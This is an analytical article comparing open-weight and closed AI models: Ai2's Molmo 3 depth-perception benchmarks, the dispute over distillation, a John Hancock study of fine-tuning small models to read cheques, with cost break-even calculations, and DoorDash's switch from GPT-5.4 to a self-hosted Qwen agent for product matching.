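Training had two stages. The first used about 12.9 million samples, each with a single image, and the second used 22.32 million distinct examples, including videos and sets of images.

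Model size seems to matter little for this kind of perception. The 4B version scores slightly higher than the 8B on both depth and distance. A small model can apparently beat a much larger one here because the larger one was trained on far fewer suitable examples. If so, the lead may not last, since Google and OpenAI could train on similar data and Ai2 has promised to publish its own data.

### Ai2's comparison with closed models

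Depth-Eval, the test behind Ai2's headline result, combines 17 datasets. The model gets a picture and a point in it, and estimates how far that point is from the camera. An estimate is correct if it is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth, so for a point 4 metres away, any estimate from 3.2 to 5 metres counts. The score is the percentage of correct estimates, averaged over the datasets. Distance-Eval applies the same rule to the distance between two points in the scene.

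In 2D MVP-Eval, the model must find the same point in several views of a scene and recognise when something hides it. The table gives Ai2's results for these three tests and three others, as reported by Local Model Watch and 智东西. A dash marks a figure missing from these sources.

| Test | Molmo 3 8B | Molmo 3 4B | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-Eval | 83.0 | 83.6 | 62.0 | – | 36.7 |
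| Distance-Eval | 76.0 | 77.3 | 58.3 | 55.2 | 36.3 |
| 2D MVP-Eval | 83.0 | – | 63.7 | 68.2 | – |
| CrossPoint (same point in another view) | 90.1 | – | 92.2 | – | – |
| PixMoPoints-Eval2, pointing | 86.8 | – | 89.0 | 83.4 | – |
| PixMoPoints-Eval2, segmentation | 68.7 | – | 69.5 | – | – |

Ai2 sorted its tests into 13 abilities. The 8B version of Molmo 3 beat GPT-6 Astra on 11 of them and Qwen3.8-27B on all 13.

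The widest gap may be on surface direction, where Faisal (2026), in *Ai2 Releases Molmo 3, an Open AI Model That Sees in 3D*, reports scores of 66.6 for the 8B version and 12.3 for GPT-6 Astra. The 8B score could be a mix-up, because the 4B trial model that Ai2 trained partly on poor labels also scored 66.6, but GPT-6 Astra is far behind either way.

Gemini 4 Argon is slightly ahead of Molmo 3 on pointing and segmentation, the two skills for which Molmo 3 has dedicated heads. Specialised software can be better still. Meta's SAM 3, built only for segmentation, scored 92.2 on the SACo/Gold segmentation test, while Molmo 3 8B scored 84.0. But on depth, Molmo 3 also beat the specialists in Ai2's comparison. MoGe-2 scored 63.9 on Depth-Eval, and the 12-billion-parameter DepthLM scored 52.4.

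### When the developer chooses the tests

Ai2 had good reason to build 11 new tests for this release, since existing ones neglected 3D perception. But the new tests cover many of the same skills as its new training data, which gives Molmo 3 an advantage. Its training examples probably resemble the test questions in format and in the kind of scene they show, while the format and scenes were new to Gemini and GPT-6 Astra.

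The results for matching points across views suggest how much the choice of test can matter. Molmo 3 8B leads Gemini 4 Argon by 19 points on 2D MVP-Eval but trails it by 2 on CrossPoint, which tests a similar skill. The tests differ in difficulty and in what counts as correct, so neither result is wrong, but either one alone would be a poor guide to which model is better at the task.

There are also signs that the lead on 3D perception is real. Ai2 tested how well models can work out a camera's field of view, the angle that the picture takes in, on two older image collections from other institutions. On MegaDepth, Molmo 3 8B had an error of 2.3, compared with 3.6 for the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. On Stanford2D3D, Molmo's error was 4.6, compared with 7.0 for the best closed model, GPT-6 Astra. The best open-weight competitors had errors of more than 13 on both. Ai2 also reported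 the pointing and segmentation scores, on which Gemini did better, and it would probably have left them out if it had picked tests only to win.

Molmo 3 is probably the best current vision-language model for estimating depth from a photo, but its 21-point lead on Depth-Eval may shrink on other photos. A robotics company could test this by comparing the models' estimates with a few hundred distances measured in its own warehouse.

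The comparison is much weaker evidence about ordinary questions, such as what a sign means or why a machine has stopped, because Ai2's average for question answering covers seven tests of spatial reasoning. On those tests, the 4B version scored 64.5 and Qwen3.8-27B scored 55.1. On long videos, Molmo 3 does slightly worse than Molmo 2, which did well for its size. According to *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people who judged the models' answers ranked Molmo 2 ahead of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though those closed models date from 2025. Ai2 rules out coding, tool use and operating a computer as uses for Molmo 3, and the model supports only English.

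### Distillation from closed models

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. For example, a developer can send a million pictures to a closed model and train a new model on the captions and answers it returns. This costs much less than paying people to write the same material. When the first Molmo came out, Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Molmo and PixMo* that the strongest open-weight vision-language models relied on distillation.

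If open models learn mainly in this way, their accuracy depends on the closed ones. They copy the closed models' mistakes as well as their skills, and they can improve only after a better closed model appears. Suppliers of closed models can also try to prevent this training, for instance by blocking accounts that send suspicious numbers of requests, and then the next open-weight model might be no better than the last.

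This dependence has become a political issue. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). In talks in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, 2026, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors.

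The dispute is also about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Raschka measured a lag of two to four months for most leading open-weight models, which fits both accounts because a developer would trail its rivals whether it copied them or was just a little slower. Moonshot AI's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen models had some of the best open-weight scores on general image tests, so if the official is right, open-weight users rely on closed suppliers more than they may realise.

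Ai2 set out to avoid this with Molmo 2. Clark, Zhang and colleagues describe nine new datasets, "all collected without the use of closed VLMs" (vision-language models). People did much of the work. For one dataset, annotators described 104,000 videos aloud, because people give more detail when they speak than when they type. Software then transcribed the recordings and added details from an earlier Molmo model. The resulting descriptions averaged 924 words, compared with 547 for LLaVA-Video-178K, an earlier dataset.

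The claim is true only in the narrow sense that no closed model was given the images or videos. For another dataset, annotators wrote 140,000 questions about videos, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model from Anthropic, drafted the answers from written descriptions by an early version of Molmo 2. The annotators then accepted or revised the drafts. A further 72,000 questions about sets of pictures went through the same process. Clark and colleagues' statement that they built all their data "without distilling from proprietary models" is therefore harder to accept. Ai2 reused Molmo 2's fine-tuning data for Molmo 3, so the new model was probably also trained on some of Claude's wording.

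For Molmo 3's 3D skills, Ai2 took the training answers from measured and cross-checked geometry. These are better than Gemini 4 Argon's depth estimates, which are wrong 38% of the time on Depth-Eval. For this kind of task, an open developer doesn't need a closed model's answers and would be worse off training on them.

### Parts from Alibaba and Google

Ai2 did not build Molmo 3 from scratch. The 8B version started from Qwen3-8B and the 4B version from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, both language models from Alibaba. The vision encoder in each is based on Google's SigLIP 2. (The version names seem to count only the language model, since Ai2's *Molmo3*, the download page, lists the complete models at 5 and 9 billion parameters.)

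Alibaba is one of the six companies that the US agencies accused. It released the Qwen3 models more than a year before the accusation and has not published their training data, so outsiders can't tell whether the models learned from American closed models. Molmo 3 may therefore have inherited material that Ai2 would have kept out of its own datasets.

Both versions of Molmo 3 use Qwen, but Ai2 built one version of Molmo 2 on OLMo, its own language model with public training data. That version scored 66.5% on PointBench, about 2 points less than the Qwen-based Molmo 2 8B. It had 7 billion parameters rather than 8, so the gap may not be due entirely to the training data.

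The release was also incomplete at first. On release day the download page offered only the two models, although Wiggers describes Molmo 3 as having open weights, data and code. On 4 December 智东西 noted that the training code was still to come. Until the data and code appear, Molmo 3 is open-weight but not fully open. Ai2 published the data for the earlier Molmo models, so there is little reason to doubt that it will release the rest.

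Molmo 3's weights are under the Apache 2.0 licence, and anyone can download them without registering. Finding a company to host them may be harder. Molmo 2 8B has had no provider since 3 April 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests on to hosting companies, according to OpenRouter's *AllenAI* page for the model. That was less than three months after OpenRouter listed it. Customers who want to use Molmo 3 in a product should probably plan to run it on their own hardware.

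## Bank cheques: a fine-tuned open model against prompted closed ones

Molmo 3's lead on depth probably came from training data that suited the task. A company can do the same on a small scale by fine-tuning an open-weight model on its own paperwork. Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this at the American insurer John Hancock with images of bank cheques. After training on about 3,000 of them, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model read all four required details correctly on 88.9% of the test cheques. GPT-5, given only instructions, did so on 41.7%.

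The researchers also estimated that self-hosting a tuned model becomes cheaper than using an API at about 439,000 documents a month. But that figure is for a smaller, much less accurate model than the one that scored 88.9%. It is also based on an API price more than ten times that of the cheapest new closed models.

### Four details on a cheque

Real cheques contain names and account numbers, so companies can rarely publish them. Patel and colleagues generated 3,748 images of US business cheques instead. Their software printed made-up values onto cheque templates and degraded about 90% of the images to varying extents. The models had to return the payee, the amount, the date and the bank, which was always Chase, Citi or Bank of America.

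The researchers used 2,998 cheques for training and kept 750 for testing. The two sets came from different rows of the table of values and had different backgrounds, so a model could not do well just by memorising the training cheques. Every model got the same prompt and had to answer in JSON, a standard text format for structured data. If the software couldn't read an answer, all four details counted as missed.

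The study covered eleven systems. Five were closed: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 combined with a separate text-recognition program, and Microsoft's Azure Content Understanding. Five were small open-weight models, two from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL family and three from Hugging Face's SmolVLM family. The eleventh read the text with Microsoft's recognition software and searched it with hand-written patterns instead of a language model, and it never got a whole cheque right.

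### How LoRA works

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input by large matrices of weights. Full fine-tuning adjusts every number in those matrices. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, trains only a small correction to each matrix. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, starts from the hypothesis that the change a model needs for a new task is simple enough to describe with far fewer numbers than the matrix itself contains. For each matrix, the process is as follows:

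1. The software freezes the original matrix W₀, which has m rows and n columns.
2. It adds two thin matrices: A, with r rows and n columns, and B, with m rows and r columns. The number r is the rank, which Patel and colleagues set to 16. The product BA has the same dimensions as W₀.
3. A starts with small random numbers and B with zeros. BA is therefore zero, and at first the model behaves exactly as it did before.
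4. During training, the layer turns an input x into the output y = W₀x + (α / r)BAx. The software compares the model's answer with the correct one and adjusts only A and B to reduce the error. *AILoRA* (2025) describes α / r as a scaling factor. Patel and colleagues set α to 32, so the correction counts double.
5. When training ends, the software can add the correction to W₀ for good. The matrix stays the same size, so the tuned model needs no extra computation, as *BaLoRA* (2026) points out.

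A 2,048-by-2,048 matrix has about 4.2 million numbers. At rank 16, A and B together have 65,536, or 1.6% as many. The researchers trained 1.08% of all the parameters in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen and 1.23% in the 7-billion-parameter one.

Each Qwen model took 6 to 14 hours to train on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) with 80 GB of memory. Even at $10 an hour, that would cost at most $140. Collecting the examples costs far more. Patel and colleagues estimate that having people label real cheques would cost $2 per document, or about $6,000 for a training set of this size. The SmolVLM models are small enough that the researchers retrained all their weights, in 2 to 5 hours each.

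### Accuracy before and after tuning

The table gives each model's F1 over all four details and the share of cheques on which it got all four right.

| Model | F1, untuned | Whole cheque right, untuned | F1, tuned | Whole cheque right, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Closed** | | | | |
| GPT-5 | 0.928 | 41.7% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 with text recognition | 0.917 | 40.7% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.909 | 45.4% | – | – |
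| Azure Content Understanding | 0.889 | 33.1% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.857 | 14.8% | – | – |
| **Open-weight** | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.921 | 50.7% | 0.985 | 88.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.847 | 24.5% | 0.983 | 88.4% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.504 | 0.4% | 0.906 | 46.7% |
| SmolVLM-500M | 0.000 | 0.0% | 0.854 | 45.1% |
| SmolVLM2-256M | 0.000 | 0.0% | 0.726 | 22.4% |

Before any tuning, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen was almost level with GPT-5 on F1 and 9 points ahead on whole cheques. This is a much better result for an open-weight model than one would expect from most general image tests. Reading printed words in known places is easy compared with solving puzzles, so a small model is at less of a disadvantage.

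Tuning then raised the whole-cheque score by 38 points. The gain is mostly in dates and payees. The tuned 7B model had an F1 of 0.960 on dates, compared with 0.795 for the best closed system, and 0.935 on payees, compared with 0.874. On amounts it scored 0.992, no better than GPT-4.1 with text recognition, at 0.994.

After tuning, the 3B and 7B models performed almost equally well. When the researchers repeated the training with three other random divisions of the cheques, each model's F1 varied by about as much as the gap between them, so the extra 4 billion parameters made little or no difference. The smallest models improved most. Before tuning, the two with under a billion parameters kept repeating a number until they ran out of tokens. The 256-million-parameter model still gave unreadable answers on 30.7% of cheques after tuning, which makes it hard to use for anything important.

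Even the best tuned model made at least one mistake on about one cheque in nine. Mid-sized open models often confused similar-looking letters in payees' names, for example reading "Zachary Villegas" as "Zachary Villages". A company would still need a way to catch such errors before paying.

### Why the closed models got dates wrong

Dates were the hardest detail for every closed system except Azure Content Understanding, which did slightly worse on payees. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned about 990 dates for the 750 cheques, and 304 of them were right, a precision of 31%. GPT-4.1 returned 337 wrong dates. Patel and colleagues attribute these errors to the models returning every piece of text that looks like a date, not just the date of the cheque. The tuned Qwen models learned from examples which part of the cheque to copy.

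This can only be part of the explanation for Claude. A model that listed every date on each cheque would nearly always include the right one, but Claude found the right one on only 41% of the cheques. The dates were legible enough, since GPT-4.1's precision of 65% implies that it read more than 600 of them correctly on the same images. Claude's reported recall is 99%, apparently because the scoring counts a wrong date as a false output but not also as a missed one. This scoring would raise F1 for any model that gives wrong answers instead of leaving fields empty, so the share of whole cheques read correctly is the safer figure for comparing these systems.

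Better instructions did not help GPT-4.1 much. Five changes, including a higher image resolution, a reminder of the date format and examples of rotated cheques, raised its accuracy on dates only from about 79% to 81%. The paper reports no similar experiment with Claude, whose errors were far worse and might have had a different cause.

The four details also leave out a check that matters to banks. A cheque states its amount twice, in figures and in words, and a mismatch can be a sign of fraud. *CARLAR Influence* (Choi, Paul and Singh, 2026), a study from the bank BNY, tested GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on public images of 243 cheques. The dataset's labels showed two different amounts for 124 of the cheques and left one amount blank for the rest. When the researchers blacked out only the figures, GPT-4.1 still returned two equal amounts for 73.7% of the cheques and Claude for 49.0%.

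The models may have filled in the hidden amount from the visible one, although Choi and colleagues caution that equal answers alone do not prove this. Either way, an automatic comparison of the two amounts would not flag these cheques. The models also often reported high confidence in these answers, so sending only low-confidence cases to a clerk would miss many of them. Without any training, adding a picture of a table with worked examples to the prompt raised the share of cheques on which Claude got both amounts right by 11.5 points. The gain was smaller and not statistically clear on the 124 cheques with two different amounts.

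John Hancock's cheques have only one "amount" field, so the high scores on amounts there don't measure this risk. The risk may also apply to a tuned Qwen. To train the habit out of a model, a bank would need mismatched cheques in the training set.

### Fine-tuning a closed model

The comparison at John Hancock is uneven because the open-weight models were fine-tuned on 2,998 cheques and the closed ones on none. Training examples are well suited to teaching a model which of several dates to return. A closed model would probably also make far fewer date errors after fine-tuning, if its supplier offered it.

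OpenAI introduced image fine-tuning for GPT-4o in October 2024 but is now closing the service, according to a notice added to OpenAI's *Introducing vision to the fine-tuning API* (2024). Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026. Nobody will be able to start new training from 6 January 2027, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Customers can keep using their existing fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base model.

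The service was also fairly limited. OpenAI's *Vision fine-tuning* lists only one model for images, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and allows up to 50,000 examples with images. OpenAI removes any picture that shows a person or a face, which doesn't affect most cheques but rules out training on passports and identity cards.

Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, offered image fine-tuning for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in May 2026 and named document processing as a use. Patel and colleagues could therefore have fine-tuned one of the closed models they tested. The option may not have lasted, since a later Microsoft schedule listed GPT-4.1 for retirement on 14 October.

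Google and Amazon have more current fine-tuning offers. Fine-tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on 20 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Google Cloud's *Image tuning* suggests copying tables from pictures into spreadsheets as one use for tuned Gemini models. Amazon lets customers tune Nova 2 Lite, its own closed model for text, images and video, according to AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*.

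Amazon charges the same price per token for a tuned Nova model as for the original, according to *Customize Amazon Nova models with Amazon Bedrock fine-tuning*, an Amazon article reposted by HKU SPACE AI Hub. A customer can therefore use a tuned model without paying for a GPU around the clock. The John Hancock study does not cover this option, though it may well be the best one for a company with few documents. But if Amazon retires Nova 2 Lite, the customer keeps only the labelled examples and has to tune another model.

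The closed models in the study date from 2025, as does Qwen2.5-VL. *RAPTOR+* (Abioye, Khan and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with somewhat newer models, using 223 synthetic referral forms for suspected bowel cancer, 47 of them kept for testing. Tuning raised the share of fields that Qwen3-VL-8B read correctly from 88.4% to 96.1%. Without tuning, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.2% and the larger Qwen3-VL-32B scored 95.3%. With only 47 test forms, a lead of less than one point means little. Stronger general models seem to need tuning less, at least for reading.

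The models also had to draw a box around each value they found on the form, so that a clinician could check it. The tuned model gave the right value with an accurate box for 60.6% of fields, compared with 1.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.2% for Claude. Claude drew boxes for most fields but nearly always in the wrong place, which Abioye and colleagues consider worse than drawing none. A hospital that wants staff to verify every value quickly would have a good reason to tune a model, even if the tuned model reads values no more accurately than a closed one.

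### Cheques from India and insurance forms

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at handling inputs that differ from its training examples. Patel and colleagues ran four of their tuned models on 400 Indian-style cheques from a public collection, which came from different banks and had dates with the day before the month. The F1 of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen fell from 0.983 to 0.593, and the model gave the same date, "06/05/2024", for all 400 cheques.

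The researchers trace this to their training data, in which every cheque was from 2024, so the model didn't need to learn to read the year. That explains the year but not the identical day and month, which did vary in training. Date errors also can't account for the whole drop, since a model that got every date wrong and everything else right would still score at least 0.75.

SmolVLM2-2.2B did much better, scoring 0.788, while the two smallest models fell to almost zero. The tuned 7B Qwen, the untuned models and the closed systems were not tested on these cheques, so it is unclear how much of the 3B model's loss is due to the tuning and how much to the cheques being harder. The constant date clearly comes from training, though, and it is dangerous because it looks like a normal answer. A check that flags any value repeated hundreds of times would have caught it.

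Other tuned models have kept more of their general ability. In *Visual Information Extraction from Documents via Classification-Guided Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning raised the F1 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a set of real documents from 86.4% to 93.7%, while an untuned version with 72 billion parameters reached 87.0%. On public datasets with other layouts, the tuned model scored fairly close to the untuned ones. More varied training examples probably help, and a company could add cheques from several years and countries at little extra cost.

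The John Hancock researchers also tuned the same models to read a synthetic insurance application form with 36 fields. They trained on 4,000 forms and tested on 1,000. Both Qwen models got 92.7% of the fields right, compared with 76.8% for GPT-4.1 without tuning.

That gap seems to come from checkbox-type fields, such as sex and citizenship. On nine of these, SmolVLM-500M, which scored 89.5% overall, scored 98.7% and GPT-4.1 only 47.6%. On the 22 fields with names, addresses and other text, SmolVLM-500M scored 92.9% and GPT-4.1 scored 93.4%. The nine checkbox-type fields account for the entire difference between the two models. Some of GPT-4.1's errors may be differences in wording. The researchers had already raised its overall score from 73.8% by accepting "true" where the answer key had "yes", and a tuned model learns the expected wording from its examples. If so, clearer instructions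 or a few lines of conversion code might close part of the gap with much less work than fine-tuning.

SmolVLM2-2.2B did best on the Indian cheques but produced a readable answer for only 32% of the insurance forms. A good result on one kind of document is therefore weak evidence of how well the same model and training method will work on another kind.

Both of John Hancock's tasks use clean templates made by software. Real business documents are more varied. *ParseBench* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on 2,078 pages from insurance, finance and government, and found that none was consistently strong on tables, charts, text, formatting and the location of each item. Even the best reached only about 90% on reproducing the text without gaps or inventions. A product of the researchers' own company had the top overall score, 84.9%.

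### Where the figure of 439,000 comes from

Patel and colleagues compare costs with a simple formula:

total cost = D + T × (V × c + F)

D is the one-off cost of development, T the number of months, V the number of documents a month, c the price per document and F the fixed cost per month. An API has no fixed cost. A self-hosted model has a price per document close to zero but needs a GPU, which costs the same whether it is busy or idle. (Idle time is a much bigger problem for a very large model such as Kimi K3.)

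The researchers apply the formula over 12 months to two systems. GPT-4.1 with text recognition costs $8,000 to set up and $0.003 per document. A tuned SmolVLM2-2.2B costs $15,000 to develop, including the $6,000 for labelling, and runs on a rented A10G, a fairly modest GPU, for $734 a month. The costs are equal when

15,000 + 12 × 734 = 8,000 + 12 × V × 0.003

The two options cost the same when V = 15,808 / 0.036, or about 439,000 documents a month. At 100,000 a month, the API costs $11,600 a year and the self-hosted model $23,800.

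The break-even volume depends on the development cost, which the researchers estimated themselves. It would be about 300,000 documents a month if the tuned model cost $10,000 to develop, and about 720,000 if it cost $25,000. The researchers also warn that a real deployment often needs 3 to 10 times as much engineering as this pilot, for security, monitoring and retraining.

SmolVLM2-2.2B reads only 46.7% of cheques without an error. The researchers chose it because their example requires an answer within 5 seconds, and they estimated that both Qwen models would sometimes take 8 to 10 seconds on an A10G. A company that can wait 10 seconds has no reason to choose the less accurate SmolVLM2. Both Qwen models would also meet the 5-second limit on an H100, a faster and more expensive GPU.

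The 7B Qwen would cost $17,000 to develop, and it is slower, so each GPU handles fewer documents. Its break-even volume is about 1.2 million documents a month under the study's assumptions, which include GPUs being busy 70% of the time.

But the formula leaves out the cost of mistakes, which may be larger than all the costs it includes. If a clerk spends 50 cents' worth of time on each cheque with an error, GPT-4.1 with text recognition adds about 30 cents to the average cost per cheque, because it makes an error on 59.3% of them. The tuned 7B Qwen adds less than 6 cents. At 100,000 cheques a month, the difference is about $24,000 a month, as much as the study's estimate for a year of self-hosting. The 50 cents is only an illustration, and the saving is smaller if clerks have to look at every cheque anyway. Even so, greater accuracy could easily justify tuning at volumes far below 439,000.

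### The same calculation at late-2026 prices

Closed models have become available at much lower prices than the one in the study. In November 2026, Roboflow listed Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Muse Ember at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Patel and colleagues assume about 1,500 input tokens and 80 output tokens per cheque, so the cost would be

1,500 × $0.0000001 + 80 × $0.0000005 = $0.00019

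or about $0.0002 per document. The study puts the set-up cost of a simple API connection at $5,000. With these figures, the formula gives a break-even volume of about 7.8 million documents a month, which is far more than one A10G could process.

On an A100, SmolVLM2-2.2B takes 1.47 seconds per cheque. Patel and colleagues estimate that an A10G is 1.7 times slower, so it would need 2.5 seconds. Running day and night, it could process about 1.05 million cheques a month. The monthly rent of $734 comes to $0.0007 per cheque, more than three times the API price. Adding GPUs doesn't lower the cost per cheque, because each has the same rent and capacity. On these numbers the API is cheaper at any volume, even before counting development costs.

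Batching could change that, because a GPU usually gets through more cheques per hour when it processes several together. The researchers timed only one cheque at a time. SmolVLM2-2.2B uses 4.2 GB of the A10G's 24 GB of memory, so there is room for a batch. To match the API's running costs, throughput would have to rise about three and a half times on a fully used GPU, and about five times on one that is busy 70% of the time. Gains of that size are plausible, but the researchers didn't test batching on any GPU.

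The estimated API cost may also be too low. In Roboflow's tests, Muse Ember cost $0.0009 per request, over four times the estimate for a cheque, probably in part because thinking adds output tokens. At that price, the API and a full GPU would cost roughly the same. Prices this low are not entirely new. Roboflow lists Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, from July 2025, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens, so the study could have included a very cheap model but didn't.

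The John Hancock study did not measure how accurately any of these cheap models reads the cheques. If one of them is no better than GPT-4.1, correcting its errors would cost many times more than the fraction of a cent it saves. A company could find out by running a few hundred of its own labelled cheques through each model, which would cost well under a dollar per model at these prices.

### When documents may not leave the premises

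Some organisations can't choose by price alone, because a law, a contract or their own policy restricts where documents may go. Patel and colleagues first remove every system that breaks such a rule, then those that are too inaccurate or too slow, and pick the cheapest of the rest.

In their example, a made-up rule allows only self-hosted models. This eliminates all five closed systems and the pattern-matching program, which sends each image to Microsoft for text recognition. Of the remaining systems, only the tuned SmolVLM2-2.2B meets the other requirements, so the company pays $23,800 a year instead of $11,600. Lower API prices don't affect this choice, because even a free API would break the rule. Suppliers' fine-tuning services would break it too, since the customer has to upload the training documents.

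The study calls its self-hosted models "on-prem", meaning on the company's premises, but calculates their cost using a GPU rented from Amazon's cloud. A rule that documents must stay in the building would exclude that GPU too. The company would have to buy its own hardware, and the fixed cost of $734 a month would no longer apply.

Other rules only require that data stay in a certain country, and some closed models can meet those. On 9 November 2026, Google began offering Gemini 3.8 Flash with processing inside Canada and inside Japan, according to Google Cloud. A Canadian insurer could use that service if its data only had to stay in Canada, but not if the data had to stay in the insurer's own building. The wording of the rule may therefore determine whether an organisation uses an open-weight or a closed model before anyone measures accuracy or cost.

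## DoorDash: replacing a closed model with an open one

The American delivery company DoorDash switched from a closed model to an open-weight one without any fine-tuning, whereas at John Hancock an open-weight model had to be trained on about 3,000 cheques to far outperform the closed ones. *Retrieve, Match, Escalate* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, August 2026) describes DoorDash's system, which decides whether two product listings are for the same product. For the hardest cases, DoorDash replaced GPT-5.4 with a self-hosted Qwen model. The matches Qwen reports are as reliable as GPT-5.4's. Qwen misses more true matches but costs about a seventh as much per comparison.

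### From billions of listings to the doubtful pairs

Every shop on DoorDash supplies its own product list, so the same jar of sauce may appear under many names. DoorDash tries to link each listing to one entry in a central catalogue, so that all listings for a product share the same details. There are billions of listings and tens of millions of catalogue entries. A wrong link merges two different products, such as two flavours, and a missed link leaves a duplicate.

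The system works in three stages:

1. **Retrieval:** software searches the catalogue by text, image and barcode, and keeps the 20 entries most similar to the listing.
2. **Text matching:** a small language model with 150 million parameters compares the listing with each of the 20. It uses names, sizes and barcodes but no images, and gives each pair a score from 0 to 1. Software accepts the highest-scoring pairs and rejects the lowest-scoring ones.
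3. **Agent:** a vision-language model handles the pairs in between. It receives both records with their pictures, can search the web, and answers yes or no.

DoorDash sets the upper threshold at the lowest score for which at least 98% of accepted pairs are true matches. It sets the lower threshold at the highest score that keeps at least 98% of true matches above it.

To train the text model, DoorDash had two vision-language models judge each pair independently and kept the 87% of pairs they agreed on. This produced most of the 5.3 million training pairs, which replaced 40,000 human-labelled pairs. In 43 experiments, the extra labels improved the text model more than any change to its design, and a larger model did not help.

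Listings alone don't always show whether two products match. Two listings for a six-quart Dutch oven had nearly identical names, and a trained reviewer and an auditor had both accepted them as a match. The agent searched for the barcode and found that one pot was stainless steel and the other enamelled cast iron. On hard pairs, GPT-5.4 was right 96.7% of the time, compared with 83.0% for trained reviewers. DoorDash therefore already had an accurate agent before it moved to an open-weight model.

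### Two new instructions and a limit on searching

The replacement, Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token. DoorDash quantises the weights to 8 bits each, so they take up about 35 GB of memory instead of the 70 GB needed at 16 bits. DoorDash also replaced OpenAI's web search with its own search tool.

Both models start from the same prompt, which contains rules such as that brand, product type and size must agree. DoorDash added two instructions for Qwen:

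- Only evidence from the same retailer can prove a claim about a barcode or brand.
- An empty or confusing search result is inconclusive and does not show that a barcode is fake.

The second instruction alone raised recall by 3 points on goods sold by weight, for which searches often find little. The two instructions together closed most of the gap between Qwen and GPT-5.4.

DoorDash also limited the agent to four rounds of searching. When it allowed up to 20, the agent repeated earlier searches and found nothing new. Precision and F1 were both highest at four rounds, so the limit saves money without reducing accuracy.

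Changing a prompt takes far fewer resources than fine-tuning, because it needs no training run and no large set of labelled examples. DoorDash still needed some pairs with known answers to find out which instructions helped. A company whose supplier retires a model has to do similar work, but on the supplier's schedule. DoorDash can still fine-tune Qwen, which might recover some of the lost recall.

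### Forty more missed matches per thousand

Wang and colleagues compared the two agents on hard pairs. Both had a precision of 98%, but recall was 88% for Qwen and 92% for GPT-5.4. For every 1,000 true matches that reach the agent, switching from GPT-5.4 to Qwen therefore raises the number missed by half, from 80 to 120. Each model also reports 18 or 19 wrong matches.

Switching from GPT-5.4 to Qwen probably has a small effect on the whole catalogue. In a sample of about two million listings, the first two stages linked 68.1% to a catalogue entry, and the agent raised this to 77.1%. If the agent's 9-point gain shrinks in proportion to its recall, the switch loses about 0.4 points, or 8,000 listings. The loss may be larger now, because that sample was processed with an older text model. In a separate audit, the new model accepted only 43.7% of true links by itself, which leaves many for the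 agent.

The size of the gap is also uncertain, since Wang and colleagues give no sample size or margin of error for this comparison. Qwen may not be responsible for all of it, because DoorDash changed the model and the search tool together, and a weaker search tool would also lead to missed matches. The agent gives no confidence score, so DoorDash can't recover the missed matches by lowering a threshold.

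### How much of the saving comes from the model?

A comparison by the Qwen agent costs about 7,000 times as much as one by the text model, and a comparison by GPT-5.4 costs about 50,000 times as much. Wang and colleagues publish only these ratios, not dollar amounts, so outsiders can't check them against price lists. They say the Qwen agent costs less than GPT-5.4 because DoorDash no longer pays OpenAI by the token and because its own search tool costs less than OpenAI's.

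Either change could account for much of the saving. OpenAI's product page for GPT-5.4 lists prices of $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. OpenAI also charges $10 per 1,000 web searches, plus the price of the tokens the searches return.

The table shows how the bill might divide for GPT-5.4 and four cheaper closed models, in dollars per 1,000 pairs. It uses illustrative quantities of 5,000 input tokens, 500 output tokens and two searches for an average pair.

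| Model | Tokens | OpenAI's web search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 20.00 | 20.00 | 40.00 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 15.00 | 20.00 | 35.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 7.50 | 20.00 | 27.50 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.00 | 20.00 | 26.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.75 | 20.00 | 20.75 |

Qwen and DoorDash's search tool together would have to cost $5.70, a seventh of GPT-5.4's total. If DoorDash had kept GPT-5.4 and changed only the search tool, it would have paid between $20 and $26, depending on what the tool costs to run. GPT-5.4 would then cost about four times as much as Qwen, instead of seven times. With longer answers or fewer searches, the search tool would account for less of the saving.

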